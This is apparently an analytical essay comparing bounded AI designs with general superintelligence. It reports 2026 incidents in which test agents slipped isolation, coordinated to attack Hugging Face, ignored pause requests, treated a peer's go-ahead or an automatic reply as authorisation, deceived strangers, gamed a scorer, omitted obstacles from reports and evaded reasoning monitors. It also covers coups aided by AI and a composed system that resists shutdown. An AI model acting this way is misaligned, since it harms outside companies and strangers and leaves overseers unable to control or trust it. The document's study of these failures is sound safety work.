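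Christiano's best reply is that misjudging someone's wishes usually leads to something they don't quite want, not to a machine that pursues alien goals. Even a vague understanding of people is enough to predict that users won't order their own deaths, and Christiano doubted that it was much harder to predict that they don't want to lose control of their machines. In Arbital's *Act based agents*, he describes the right interpretation of human wishes as surrounded by a huge crater of good-enough ones. An agent that lands anywhere in the crater will ask its user what to do and won't manipulate them, so people can correct its other mistakes. By this argument, an act-based agent also needs only a rough version of human values, provided it includes a willingness to accept correction.

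Yudkowsky's best reply extends his worry about Karnofsky's tools. An agent that searches for proposals its user would approve might find a lethal one that the user would approve by mistake. The agent's prediction of the user's answer would still be correct. Christiano accepted that something could go wrong if an AI optimised its plans to avoid looking objectionable, but thought a system should never do that.

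Small errors can also add up. Suppose a user would raise a vital objection in one round of orders out of 100. A predictor that always gives the most likely reply will be right 99% of the time and will never raise the objection. A real user would raise it at least once in 100 rounds with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A predictor that chose its replies at random, with the right probabilities, would avoid this failure, but it would have to know about the 1%.

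Yudkowsky also imagined ten barrels that only a human can see into. The first nine contain red balls, so the AI predicts red for the tenth, but it contains white ones. The prediction is reasonable given the AI's evidence, but to the human it is an obvious blunder. New moral questions may be like the tenth barrel, which was Yudkowsky's reason for keeping people involved.

By the end, Yudkowsky and Christiano were closer. Yudkowsky agreed that a genie able to reliably predict all its orders could probably become an acceptable pseudo-genie, but he doubted that the genies people should build would predict that well at the most critical moments. In a related exchange on Arbital, Christiano said that which problems a learning system would find hard was an empirical question. Yudkowsky worried that nobody could test this before the answer mattered, because a system might pass small tests and still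 fail in the critical case.

The evidence since then is mixed. Language models can now describe most of the objections a cancer patient might raise, which favours Christiano. But the agents in the office tests often seem to have guessed when they should have asked, and the teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment went silent to get reward. These systems seem to know more about what people want than they act on. If so, reducing what a system has to know may help less than Yudkowsky hoped, and limiting how hard it searches may help more.

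### Asking the user

A system has to notice that its instructions are ambiguous before it can ask a useful question. Arbital describes a program that learns from photographs of camouflaged tanks, all taken on sunny days, and of empty forests, all taken on cloudy days. It could learn to recognise tanks, sunshine or bright pixels. Medical records could mislead a system in the same way. If nearly all the patients who recovered went home and the others stayed in hospital, "cured" and "discharged" would fit the records about equally well. A careful system would look for a case where the two differ, such as a patient who went home to die, and ask whether it counts as a cure.

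The user also has to understand the question. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, points out that a person can't evaluate a plan based on science that nobody has taught them. People also couldn't inspect every plan an AI considers, since even one person considers millions a year. The AI would need a learned substitute for its supervisor, and the substitute's judgments might sometimes differ from the real supervisor's. Christiano's answer, in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, is to predict what the supervisor would say if they had powerful computers, many assistants and a very long time to think.

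Real checks can be occasional. If a judge examines only 1% of an AI's proposals, it can use 50 times as much computation on each as the AI did, and the checking still takes only half as much computation as the original work. Christiano hoped that a judge modestly more capable than the AI would be enough. But the AI might still think of a deception that the judge hadn't, and he called this the biggest open problem for his approach.

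Asking can also change what the user wants. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes argues that nobody has found a principled way to distinguish good counsel from manipulation, and he suspects that no useful definition of the difference exists. A designer could penalise the system for changing its user's wishes, but a patient who learns that a drug causes infertility may rightly stop wanting it. The designer could instead make the system indifferent to what the patient ends up believing, but then it would have no reason to explain the drug clearly. For a familiar treatment, the hospital can ask a second doctor to explain the options independently, but this doesn't work when no doctor understands the treatment.

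### Staying close to known examples

A system can reduce the number of questions by keeping to things that people have already accepted. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates this with a category that includes 3, 5, 13 and 19 but not 4, 14 or 28. The simplest rule that fits is "all odd numbers", which also includes 9⁹⁹⁹. A conservative but still fairly simple rule, such as "all odd numbers between 3 and 19", includes far fewer unfamiliar cases.

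The same entry uses the example of an AI making a burrito. A designer could show the AI a burrito containing botulinum toxin and label it bad, but the AI might still use ricin. A conservative concept of a burrito excludes both without anyone listing poisons, because none of the good examples contained any. Conservative planning extends this approach to methods. The AI would buy ingredients and cook them instead of building nanomachines, and would refer any unusual step to the user.

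Christiano (2016) thought this extra machinery was unnecessary if people had a process for judging burritos that they could run in practice. An AI rewarded by that process could learn which things are definitely burritos and stick to those. Without such a process, he felt "hopeless" about the AI generalising the concept correctly.

Conservatism can fail when the safe options aren't available. In an example from Armstrong's *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, an AI learns how probable different burritos are, then chooses among those its factory can print. Suppose it gives burritos containing dangerous nanomachines a total probability of one in a billion, but the factory can't print any others. Once the AI discards the unprintable burritos and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, it is certain to print a dangerous one. Armstrong adds that an irrelevant feature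 can also lead the AI to choose a dangerous burrito. If all the example burritos had the same level of radioactivity, the AI might reject normal burritos with a different level and accept a dangerous one that matched.

A conservative system, like a quantilizer, would rarely try a new treatment, but new treatments are the main reason people want a superhuman researcher. It could ask its users whether to make an exception for a new cure, but they would then have to judge a treatment unlike any they had seen.

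### Should one set of values settle the future?

The case for restraint so far has been practical, since nobody knows how to teach a machine everything people value. AIs moral case would apply even if somebody knew how. Because of instrumental convergence, the first very capable system with an open-ended goal might shape everything that follows. People who agree about ordinary life may disagree sharply about what a machine should do with a galaxy. A future built to one group's specification could therefore seem worthless to most others, even if the group meant well.

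Arbital illustrates the danger with the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to maximise glorious deaths in battle. A bounded system that cured a plague in Athens would have left later generations free to pursue other goals.

Yudkowsky designed CEV partly to meet this objection. It would work out what the Greeks would have wanted if they had learned and argued much more. It would leave options open where humanity's future decisions are unpredictable, and in his 2004 account it should accept a "no" more readily than a "yes". He also held that the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, but they would still have to decide whose wishes to include. A comment under the CEV entry lists rival answers, including equal weight for everyone now alive, equal weight for everyone who has ever lived, and weight according to present influence. Restraint postpones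 that choice, but competition, law and the people who give the orders would still shape the future, and some of those people may misuse their power.

The main argument against restraint is that it could forgo an enormous amount of good. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 of trillions, quadrillions or octillions of future lives among the stars. If value rises in proportion to the number of good lives, a one in a million chance of an octillion (10²⁷) is worth an expected 10²¹ lives, far more than are alive today. On this view, never building an open-ended system could be a terrible mistake. But a rushed attempt that ruined the future would lose just as much, so the same reasoning is also a reason for caution. Temporary restraint may lose little if the opportunity remains.

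How much we give up through restraint also depends on whether humane values are open-ended. According to the comment under the CEV entry, enough resources could satisfy people who just want happy, normal lives. But many people also care about what happens in the world beyond their own lives. Those wishes conflict because fulfilling any of them takes resources. Someone who thinks every additional happy life makes the universe better will never have enough. Nobody has carried out the reflection described in CEV, so it is unclear which of these wishes would survive it. Even a modest wish can lead to endless work. For example, a parent who wants their children to be safe can always take one more precaution.

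People with open-ended values could still use bounded systems by assigning one task at a time and deciding after each whether to continue. The open-ended pursuit would then remain with the people. They would have to word their orders carefully, though. "Write a plan for reducing disease as far as possible" is a request for a single document, and "carry out this plan" refers to a definite list of steps, but together the two orders could give a genie a sovereign's open-ended mission.

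## What can still go wrong with a bounded superintelligence?

A genie that turned those two orders into an endless mission would have obeyed its users perfectly. A bounded system can stay within every limit its designers set and still contribute to a disaster, because people choose its orders and connect it to other systems. The limits can also fail, as they did for several AI agents in 2026.

### The people who give the orders

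Yudkowsky thinks the obvious disadvantage of a task-directed system is moral hazard, meaning that it may tempt its users in ways a sovereign would not. As Arbital explains, a sovereign's developers face temptation chiefly while they are building it. They could give it a goal that favours themselves, but they may not yet have any special power over other people, who could still stop them. Once the sovereign is running, it takes no orders that anyone could abuse. A task-directed system keeps taking orders for as long as people use it, and each order it carries out can leave its users more powerful.

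Suppose a health minister controls a bounded superintelligence that carries out orders. The minister asks for a tuberculosis drug, then a cheaper way to make it, then a list of people who are spreading rumours about it, and finally a plan to win the election, because the opposition would cancel the drug programme. Each order has a clear end and needs only moderate effort, and the minister may sincerely believe that they all help patients. Limits on the system's goals and effort therefore don't distinguish the election plan from the cheaper way to make the drug.

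Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the worst case, a coup carried out with AI, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. They argue that leaders could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could also give its systems a secret loyalty that safety tests would miss, or a few officials could reserve for themselves the systems most capable of strategy, persuasion and hacking.

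A rough calculation shows why replacing people matters so much. Suppose a plot needs 200 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is

0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000035,

or about one in 29,000. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Real plotters would choose people they trust, so the first figure is too low, but the difference between the two would remain large. The machines don't need any ambitions of their own. An obedient genie would suit the plotters better than a sovereign with its own view of what is good for people.

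The best protection against misuse is to divide control. Davidson and his colleagues want AI projects to share their most capable systems with several parties, enforce rules against misuse and check for secret loyalties. For example, a genie might carry out an order only if three independent bodies all approve it. If each body has a 10% chance of approving an abusive order, all three would approve it only once in 1,000 times. But if each also wrongly rejects 10% of good orders, together they block about 27% of them. The protection against abuse also disappears if the same government appoints all three.

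Designers could instead teach the genie to refuse illegitimate orders. It would then have to distinguish an elected government's lawful emergency measures from the first step of a coup, a distinction on which even judges may disagree. It would therefore need some of the knowledge of human values that a bounded system was supposed to do without.

Limiting a system's abilities protects against misuse more directly. Controlling AlphaFold, for example, gives someone very little power to abuse. Arbital also describes a "behaviorist genie", which would have extensive knowledge of the material world but only a very limited model of human minds. It would be bad at producing propaganda, but whoever controlled it could still ask it for weapons.

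The question of whose wishes should count, raised earlier for sovereigns, also applies to bounded systems, where it becomes the question of who may give orders. Yudkowsky expects designers to overlook problems like this, because people who begin with the more modest design may never notice some of them. He advises designers to think about sovereigns first, list everything that could go wrong, and then check which problems a task-directed system really makes easier.

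### Bounded parts, unbounded whole

Several bounded systems can form an unbounded one, even if all their users mean well. Suppose a drug company uses these three services:

| Service | What it does | Its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Suggests the next step towards a stated aim | One page per request, and no power to act |
| Programmer | Writes and installs a program that meets a specification | Stops when the program passes its tests |
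| Buyer | Orders goods and computing time | $10,000 per purchase |

An employee connects the planner, the programmer and the buyer with a short script. The script queries the planner for what would most increase the number of promising compounds the company finds. It sends the answer to the programmer or the buyer, returns the result to the planner, and repeats the query.

In the first round, the planner suggests testing more molecules on a computer, so the buyer rents servers for $9,000. The programmer then installs the software, and the planner suggests more servers. If the script makes one such purchase every hour, the company spends $216,000 a day, even though no single purchase exceeds the limit. Later the planner warns that the accounts department may cancel the rentals, which it identifies as the greatest threat to the search. It recommends a prepaid contract with a second supplier,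 in instalments of $9,000.

A company might use a script to link three bounded services, including a planner and a buyer. Each service keeps to its limit, and none has any preference about staying switched on. But the script has an open-ended aim, and its reports give the planner a record of what has happened so far. Together they gather resources and resist shutdown, much as a single maximiser would. The company could prevent this by limiting the total budget and the number of rounds. That is harder if three different firms own the services, because the buyer's owner sees only a series of small, ordinary purchases. Similarly, a predictor can become an agent when a program executes its answers.

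Drexler considers the general argument for treating a group of capable agents as a single agent extraordinarily weak. This argument starts from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Drexler points out that these conditions are very easy to meet. An agent that does nothing meets them, as does one that values all outcomes equally or acts only once. A service can therefore be perfectly rational without having any goals that extend beyond the end of its current job.

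A group of rational agents also doesn't have to behave like a larger rational agent. If the planner scores a point for each plan the company accepts, and a critic scores a point for each serious flaw it finds, there is no standard way to combine their scores into one utility function, because nobody has said how many accepted plans a flaw is worth. Their conflict is useful to the company because it can consult one without the other, which it couldn't do with a single mind. Drexler adds that the company can prevent the two from colluding by using fixed functions, programs that can't negotiate or adjust their behaviour to suit another program's purposes.

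He accepts that people could combine services into something equivalent to a single general agent, and that dangerous behaviour could emerge without anyone planning it. He expects harmful interactions between services to be routine, and thinks researchers would learn from them long before facing anything that could transform the world.

Drexler is right that intelligence alone doesn't turn the planner, programmer and buyer into one agent. In this example, an employee combined them with a few lines of code, and the question in the script gave them a common aim. Drexler's protection against collusion also depends on the services being fixed functions. Today's AI agents read messages while they work and change their plans in response, so they can begin to cooperate without a script.

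### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. Each agent's assignment was limited to breaking into one program through one known weakness and returning a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. OpenAI had set up controls to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the agents got around both restrictions.

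OpenAI let three outside researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigate its agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that roughly 1,200 agents found an unauthorised message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

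These counts are approximate. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which often made mistakes. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiment, so most of them never took part.

The agents on the message board had often received an impossible task. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed came from those 198. Most of the agents had already worked out the right flag without breaking into the program. But they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they got it, and Wijk and colleagues think they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. Most of the agents had kept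 working after they had the answer, rather like the enchanted broomstick that keeps carrying water to a cauldron that is almost certainly full.

In the incident, bounded agents also achieved things together that none could have done alone. One agent became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of jobs. Others ran experiments that might ruin their own chances of success, because the results would help the group. OpenAI believes they learned this from training in which it let agents work together on a shared task, another example of narrow training having broad effects.

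Even so, the agents didn't always cooperate. They interfered with each other's work and ignored requests to pause. Some left when they saw what the others were doing, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. These conflicts fit Drexler's view that a group of agents need not act as one, but they didn't prevent the agents from breaking into a company.

OpenAI had run the test without many of the protections it gives its customers. It later found that a model in this kind of test can compromise infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when it runs with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. But a company that ran a hundred times as many agents could still expect as many break-ins as before. OpenAI also says that its current monitors, which read the agents' reasoning, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. It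 improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they may do less well against a new kind of misbehaviour.

### Limits the agents misunderstood, and limits they ignored

An instruction can fail because the agent misunderstands it. The security firm Irregular found that it had mistakenly given OpenAI's models internet access during a test. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the models broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company they were supposed to attack. They may have been following their instructions as well as they could, since the testers had a boundary in mind but the models could not tell from the name which company was real.

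The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports that it ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks, with live internet access so that they could download tools. Anthropic's Mythos took 17 unsanctioned actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Axios reports that the models created fake identities and sent deceptive emails, and that AISI had to notify the people they had contacted. The 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, so they aren't 19 independent failures.

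AISI's instructions listed the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not. But the instructions didn't explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet, and OpenAI notes that AISI considers this a possible cause. This is only a partial excuse, because a human security tester with the same instructions would probably have understood that being allowed to download tools didn't mean they could deceive strangers.

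Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face understood their limits. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that recognised the attack as outside their assignment and joined anyway. In one case from OpenAI's account, an agent stopped because it had no permission to harm a real company. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

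AISI examined this kind of behaviour more systematically before the release of OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. It gave the model a security test in a world simulated by other language models, so nothing Astra did could hurt anyone. It also switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour, to see what the model would attempt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra created fake people to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

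Astra completed a full supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI then tightened the wording of its instructions to limit Astra to a list of local systems, but the model still occasionally completed such attacks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Vague wording therefore can't explain all of its behaviour.

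Designers of task-directed systems want them to ask before doing anything drastic, but asking protects people only if someone with authority answers and the system waits for the answer. Astra often asked for permission, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

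AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation of these results. Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs that the world wasn't real. That could bias the figure in either direction, because a model that suspects it is in a simulation might be more careful in case testers are watching, or less careful because nobody can get hurt.

OpenAI's own tests were more favourable to Astra, which stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. Both results could be right, since Astra might behave better in everyday programming and worse in a security test that rewards breaking into things. If so, better average behaviour gives little assurance about a rare situation where the damage could be much greater.

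### After GPT-6 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Testing found the problem before customers had the model, as it should.

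OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi, describes the model's results on most alignment tests as similar to those of GPT-6 Astra. However, the newer model is more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work, shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested, and in some tests is better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Thezvi argues that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since newer models face harder challenges and their test results are more likely to mislead.

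Whatever limits a bounded system has, its designer has to check that they work before trusting them, but a system that can recognise a test may keep to its limits only during the test.

### Which limits did these cases test?

The agents in these cases had small assignments, but they were general systems that could write software, deceive people and plan over long periods. Their developers told them what to do and expected them to stay within that job. The cases are strong evidence against relying on instructions alone to bound a capable general agent. None of these tests used a quantilizer, an impact measure, or a model that lacked the knowledge needed to attack a computer. A system like AlphaFold couldn't have joined the attack on Hugging Face, whatever its task and however long it ran.

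The July incident is also evidence against relying on imperfect isolation. OpenAI had blocked the agents' internet access, but they still needed a way to install software, and that gave them something to exploit. BoMAI's safety depends on a much stricter barrier, which is partly why it would be less useful. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI has resumed training its most capable models after cutting off their internet access. Cutting off access relies less on the models' obedience, but it has to work better than the controls did in July.

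Some indirect evidence favours limiting effort. OpenAI found that agents using extreme amounts of reasoning drove most of the incident, and that some turned to riskier strategies as they reasoned more. A cap might have stopped them earlier. But impossible tasks could have caused both the long reasoning and the cheating. To learn how much the effort itself mattered, OpenAI would need to run the same tasks with different caps.

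OpenAI is also changing what counts as finishing. It now trains its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is impossible, and it rewards them for recognising this. A simple model shows what such a reward has to achieve. Suppose an accepted solution scores 1, an honest report of failure scores *e*, and anything else scores 0. The agent has a probability *h* of solving the task honestly and a probability *c* of getting away with cheating. If it maximises its expected score, it will report failure only when

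*e* > *h* and *e* > *c*

On an impossible task, *h* is 0. If cheating works 60% of the time, *e* must be above 0.6 to make the agent stop. But the agent would then also abandon every genuine problem it had less than a 60% chance of solving, including most of the difficult research people want from a superintelligence. If better checks reduce *c* to 10%, *e* can be just over 0.1, and the agent will attempt much harder problems. OpenAI is therefore also expanding its checks on how a model completes a task. But the calculation treats *c* as fixed, and the agents in July spent days trying to raise it.

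## How do bounded systems compare with fully general superintelligence?

Failures like these are a reason to avoid bounded systems only if something else would do better. One alternative is a sovereign aligned with humane values. Another is a corrigible general system, which would be just as capable but would let people change its goals or switch it off. The table compares both with three kinds of bounded system:

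| System | What designers must get right | Cost of a mistake | Human work | Benefits forgone | Protection against others' unsafe AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-specific | What to leave out of its abilities | Usually one bad result, such as a toxic drug | High, since people do all the other steps | Solutions that cross fields | Little, unless its field is defence |
| Non-agentic | What counts as a true answer | A bad decision by someone who trusts the answer | High, since people choose and act | Speed | Warnings and advice |
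| Task-directed | The order, its side effects and when to ask | One botched task, which may be irreversible | Moderate, for orders and approvals | Long projects without supervision | Possibly strong, if someone orders it |
| Corrigible general | Its willingness to accept correction | Small if correction still works, otherwise enormous | Low to moderate | Few | Strong, if it keeps up with rivals |
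| Aligned sovereign | Humane values, or a way to work them out | Possibly the whole future | Almost none after launch | People's own say in what happens | Strongest |

Suppose an aligned sovereign would be worth 100, a misaligned one −100, and a world with only bounded systems 40. If the sovereign has a probability *p* of being aligned, building it is the better bet only when

100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) > 40, which means *p* > 0.7

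The numbers are invented, and they leave out the option to wait. People who rely on bounded systems for 50 years can still build a sovereign afterwards, once they have thought harder about what they value. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord call such a period the "long reflection". Nobody could switch from a misaligned sovereign back to bounded systems. But waiting harms anyone who dies of a disease that the sovereign would have cured, and it works only if nobody else builds an unsafe system in the meantime.

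### Dai's five strategies

Wei Dai compared bounded and unbounded AI directly in 2019. He described five ways in which AI safety research might lead to a good future, and rated each of them. These are some of his ratings:

| Strategy | What the AI does | Difficulty of making it safe | Reliance on human judgement | Lead over rivals required | Needs global coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign singleton | Takes over the world and runs it according to human values | Very high | Low | High | No |
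| Pivotal tool | Performs one decisive act, then waits for orders | Medium | High | High | No |
| Corrigible contender | Serves its users' short-term wishes and competes with other AIs | High | High | None | No |
| Interim quality-of-life improver | Cures diseases and the like while the world holds back stronger AI | Low | Medium | None | Yes |
| Research assistant | Helps a project extend its lead | Low | Medium | Low | No |

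The pivotal tool, the interim improver and the research assistant are all bounded, and Dai considers them easier to make safe than the other two. But the pivotal tool requires a large lead, the interim improver requires the world's powers to agree, and the research assistant only helps prepare for another strategy. A corrigible contender needs neither a lead nor an agreement, but it has to match its rivals, so its designers can't give up any ability for safety.

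The ratings for human judgement reflect more than the risk of careless or corrupt users. Dai worried that AI might give people power faster than their morals could adapt, or persuade them with moral arguments that are convincing but wrong. One reader thought the rating for the pivotal tool was too high, because careful developers might use it to prevent such problems. The reply was that careful developers make failure less likely, but the plan still depends on them just as much.

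### What a general system could do better

A system confined to one field may solve the wrong problem. Suppose a new tuberculosis drug cures 95% of patients who finish the treatment, but they must take tablets every day for months, so only 60% finish and it cures 57% overall. Another drug cures only 85% of those who finish, but it needs just one injection a month, so 90% finish and it cures about 77% overall. A system limited to chemistry would recommend the tablets, while one that also accounted for patients' work, travel and habits could recommend the injection. Users could tell the narrow system to consider how many patients would finish each treatment, but only if they thought of it themselves.

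Broad experience also helps in situations that nobody planned for. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that experts avoid the worst mistakes, so records of their work contain few examples of those mistakes. A system trained on those records may behave very badly outside routine use. If it could try things for itself, it would soon discover these gaps, though a medical system should do so in a simulation and not on patients.

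A more autonomous system would also leave fewer decisions to people who might get them wrong. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the computer to check for blunders. By about 2007, players increasingly lost through their own mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square. But everyone agrees on what counts as winning in chess, while in medicine patients have to say what they want, and they couldn't do that if people were removed from the decisions.

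Speed is harder to assess. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models discovery as a series of tests. With probability β, a system picks the best available hypothesis. Otherwise it picks one at random from a pool in which a fraction *r* would lead to progress. The probability that its next test leads to progress is

π(β) = β + (1 − β)*r*

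With *r* = 0.1, a very intelligent system with β = 0.9 makes progress in 91% of its tests, and an ordinary one with β = 0.1 in 19%, so the intelligent system needs about a fifth as many tests to make the same progress. Its advantage grows if good hypotheses are rarer, but can never exceed a factor of nine, the ratio of the two values of β.

The intelligent system also has to wait for each result. In Luuk's simulations, even a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each took one. A tuberculosis trial that has to follow patients for six months will take at least that long, however intelligent the system is. The simulations illustrate Luuk's assumptions and aren't evidence about real systems, and they leave out knowledge gained by reasoning alone. They suggest that a general system would save the most time in software, where tests are quick.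 But people would also have the least time there to notice a mistake and intervene.

### Would tools turn into agents?

Gwern argues that competition will push people to replace tools with agents, because customers want results more than advice. A driver, for example, wants directions only in order to arrive. Keeping a person in the loop also slows the system down. If human approval takes half the time of each trading decision, then by Amdahl's law even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. A competitor that removes the person will make the trades first.

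Gwern also argues that agents will become more intelligent than tools, because acting helps a system learn. Suppose a drug becomes toxic at one of 1,000 dose levels, and a system has to find that level. If someone else picks the doses at random, the system may need around 1,000 tests. If it picks them itself, it can test the middle dose, rule out half the range and repeat. Ten tests are then enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A system can also choose which data to learn from, how long to work on each problem and which tools to use. AlphaGo reached professional level by learning from human games, but became superhuman by playing against itself.

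One argument is that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can do everything a tool does by answering questions and taking no other action. This assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when to do nothing. It also compares only performance, and an agent that performs better may be more dangerous.

A tool AI might recommend that it be made an agent. In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong supposes that someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses only the resources they control. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be more effective than all the others, so an honest answer might be to let the AI carry out the work.

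Much of this is compatible with a bounded system. Choosing its own training examples doesn't give a system goals about the outside world. Trading programs act without waiting for approval, but the firms that run them tightly restrict what they may do. Some critics of Gwern's argument think that training on huge fixed datasets provides most of a model's intelligence, and that the part that makes it an agent can be small. Developers have since achieved large gains through reinforcement learning, which supports Gwern's argument. But a model can learn to solve mathematical problems this way without acting on anything outside its computer.

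Gwern's case is strong against systems that are only allowed to give advice, but much weaker against agents with small jobs. Drexler expects bounded services to win economically even though agency has advantages. Gwern accepts that laws, or fear of rare disasters, might slow or stop the move to agents, but expects the pressure to build them to continue.

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind take a similar view. They accept that a superhuman system doesn't have to be an agent, and mention oracles, the Scientist AI and systems that pursue only short-term rewards. But they expect fully autonomous agents to have the most impact, because human supervision is slow and expensive. They add that an agent with less feedback relies more on its own internal objectives, which makes it more likely to pursue unintended instrumental goals.

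### The price of approval

Suppose a hospital's AI makes 1,000 decisions a day, and a doctor needs five minutes to check each one. The checking takes

1,000 × 5 / 60 ≈ 83 hours a day,

which is full-time work for more than ten doctors. The problem grows with the number of decisions. Anthropic's automatic monitor checked more than a billion in August 2026. At five minutes each, people would have needed over 83 million hours, or about 520,000 full-time staff for the month.

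The hospital could ask the doctor to check only the decisions that look risky. If a filter picks out 2% of them, the doctor needs 100 minutes a day. But if five of the 1,000 daily decisions are dangerous and the filter catches 80% of those, one dangerous decision a day goes ahead unchecked. The doctor could instead approve a whole treatment plan and let the system carry out the steps, which works as long as the patient responds as expected.

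One doctor could also check all 1,000 decisions in about eight hours by spending 30 seconds on each, but might end up approving nearly everything. Gwern points out that the more people trust a tool, the less carefully they check its answers, and that they can lose the skill to check them. If doctors no longer understand the decisions they sign, their review adds little safety and still has to be paid for.

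However, the delay from requiring authorisation is also part of the protection. In one of Luuk's simulations of a digital field, the intelligent system was 8.6 times as fast as the ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when a tenth of the steps needed authorisation. The intelligent system wasted little time on bad ideas, so waiting for permission took up a larger share of its time than of the ordinary system's. Luuk recommends requiring authorisation for the most dangerous actions, but warns that companies have an incentive to weaken the requirement because it takes time.

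Luuk prefers restricting what a system may do and know to relying on limits to its intelligence. He accepts that less intelligent systems made slower progress in all of his simulations. But if an AI were improving itself very quickly, its operators couldn't reduce its intelligence in time. If it were improving slowly, they would also have time to restrict its access and knowledge. A system of modest intelligence can still do great harm if someone gives it dangerous instructions and control of a power station.

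Limiting intelligence also makes a system less useful, which is a problem for companies that compete on ability. The restrictions Luuk prefers reduce usefulness too, since a drug researcher who can't use the laboratory or read about toxins will find fewer drugs. But people can lift these restrictions for a particular job and restore them afterwards. Luuk also repeats Bostrom's warning that if people severely limit one system's intelligence, another may set off the intelligence explosion instead.

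### If someone else builds an unbounded system

Bostrom's warning applies to every kind of bound. A perfectly safe drug-designing AI does not stop a company in another country from building a dangerous sovereign. Bagiński likewise expects bounded AI to prevent catastrophe only if developers adopt it widely.

Voluntary restraint can fail even if each developer is quite cautious. Suppose ten organisations could build an unbounded system, and each has a 5% chance of doing so in any given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back for ten years is

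0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

Real organisations watch each other, so one company's decision to go ahead might push others to follow, but a credible agreement could lead them all to hold back.

Bounded systems could make the world harder to attack, for example by repairing weaknesses in software or designing vaccines. They could also help inspectors find secret training runs, or help researchers make more general systems safe. These uses would give defenders more time against a moderately capable rival. It is much less clear that they would be enough against a fully general superintelligence that could look for weaknesses the defenders had missed.

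Some researchers have therefore considered a pivotal act, a single action large enough to end the danger from other, unsafe AI projects. One of Arbital's examples is to use a task-directed system to upload 50 safety researchers as emulations that think 1,000 times faster than people. Together they would do 50,000 person-years of thinking in a year. Another is to prevent anyone else from creating a hostile superintelligence, perhaps by disabling the hardware it would need. The system's owners would order one such act, and the system would then stop.

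A pivotal act would conflict with most of the limits that make a system modest. A system confined to chemistry couldn't disable the world's AI hardware, and an impact measure that worked well would rule it out. The owners would need a system with broad abilities that accepted enormous side effects once and then returned to its limits, and they would have to write the order correctly. One participant in the discussion of Dai's strategies suggested asking for the ability to shut down unsafe AI projects with as little disruption to the world as possible, and telling the system to interpret this as its users intended. Much of the difficulty is in getting a system to follow that last instruction.

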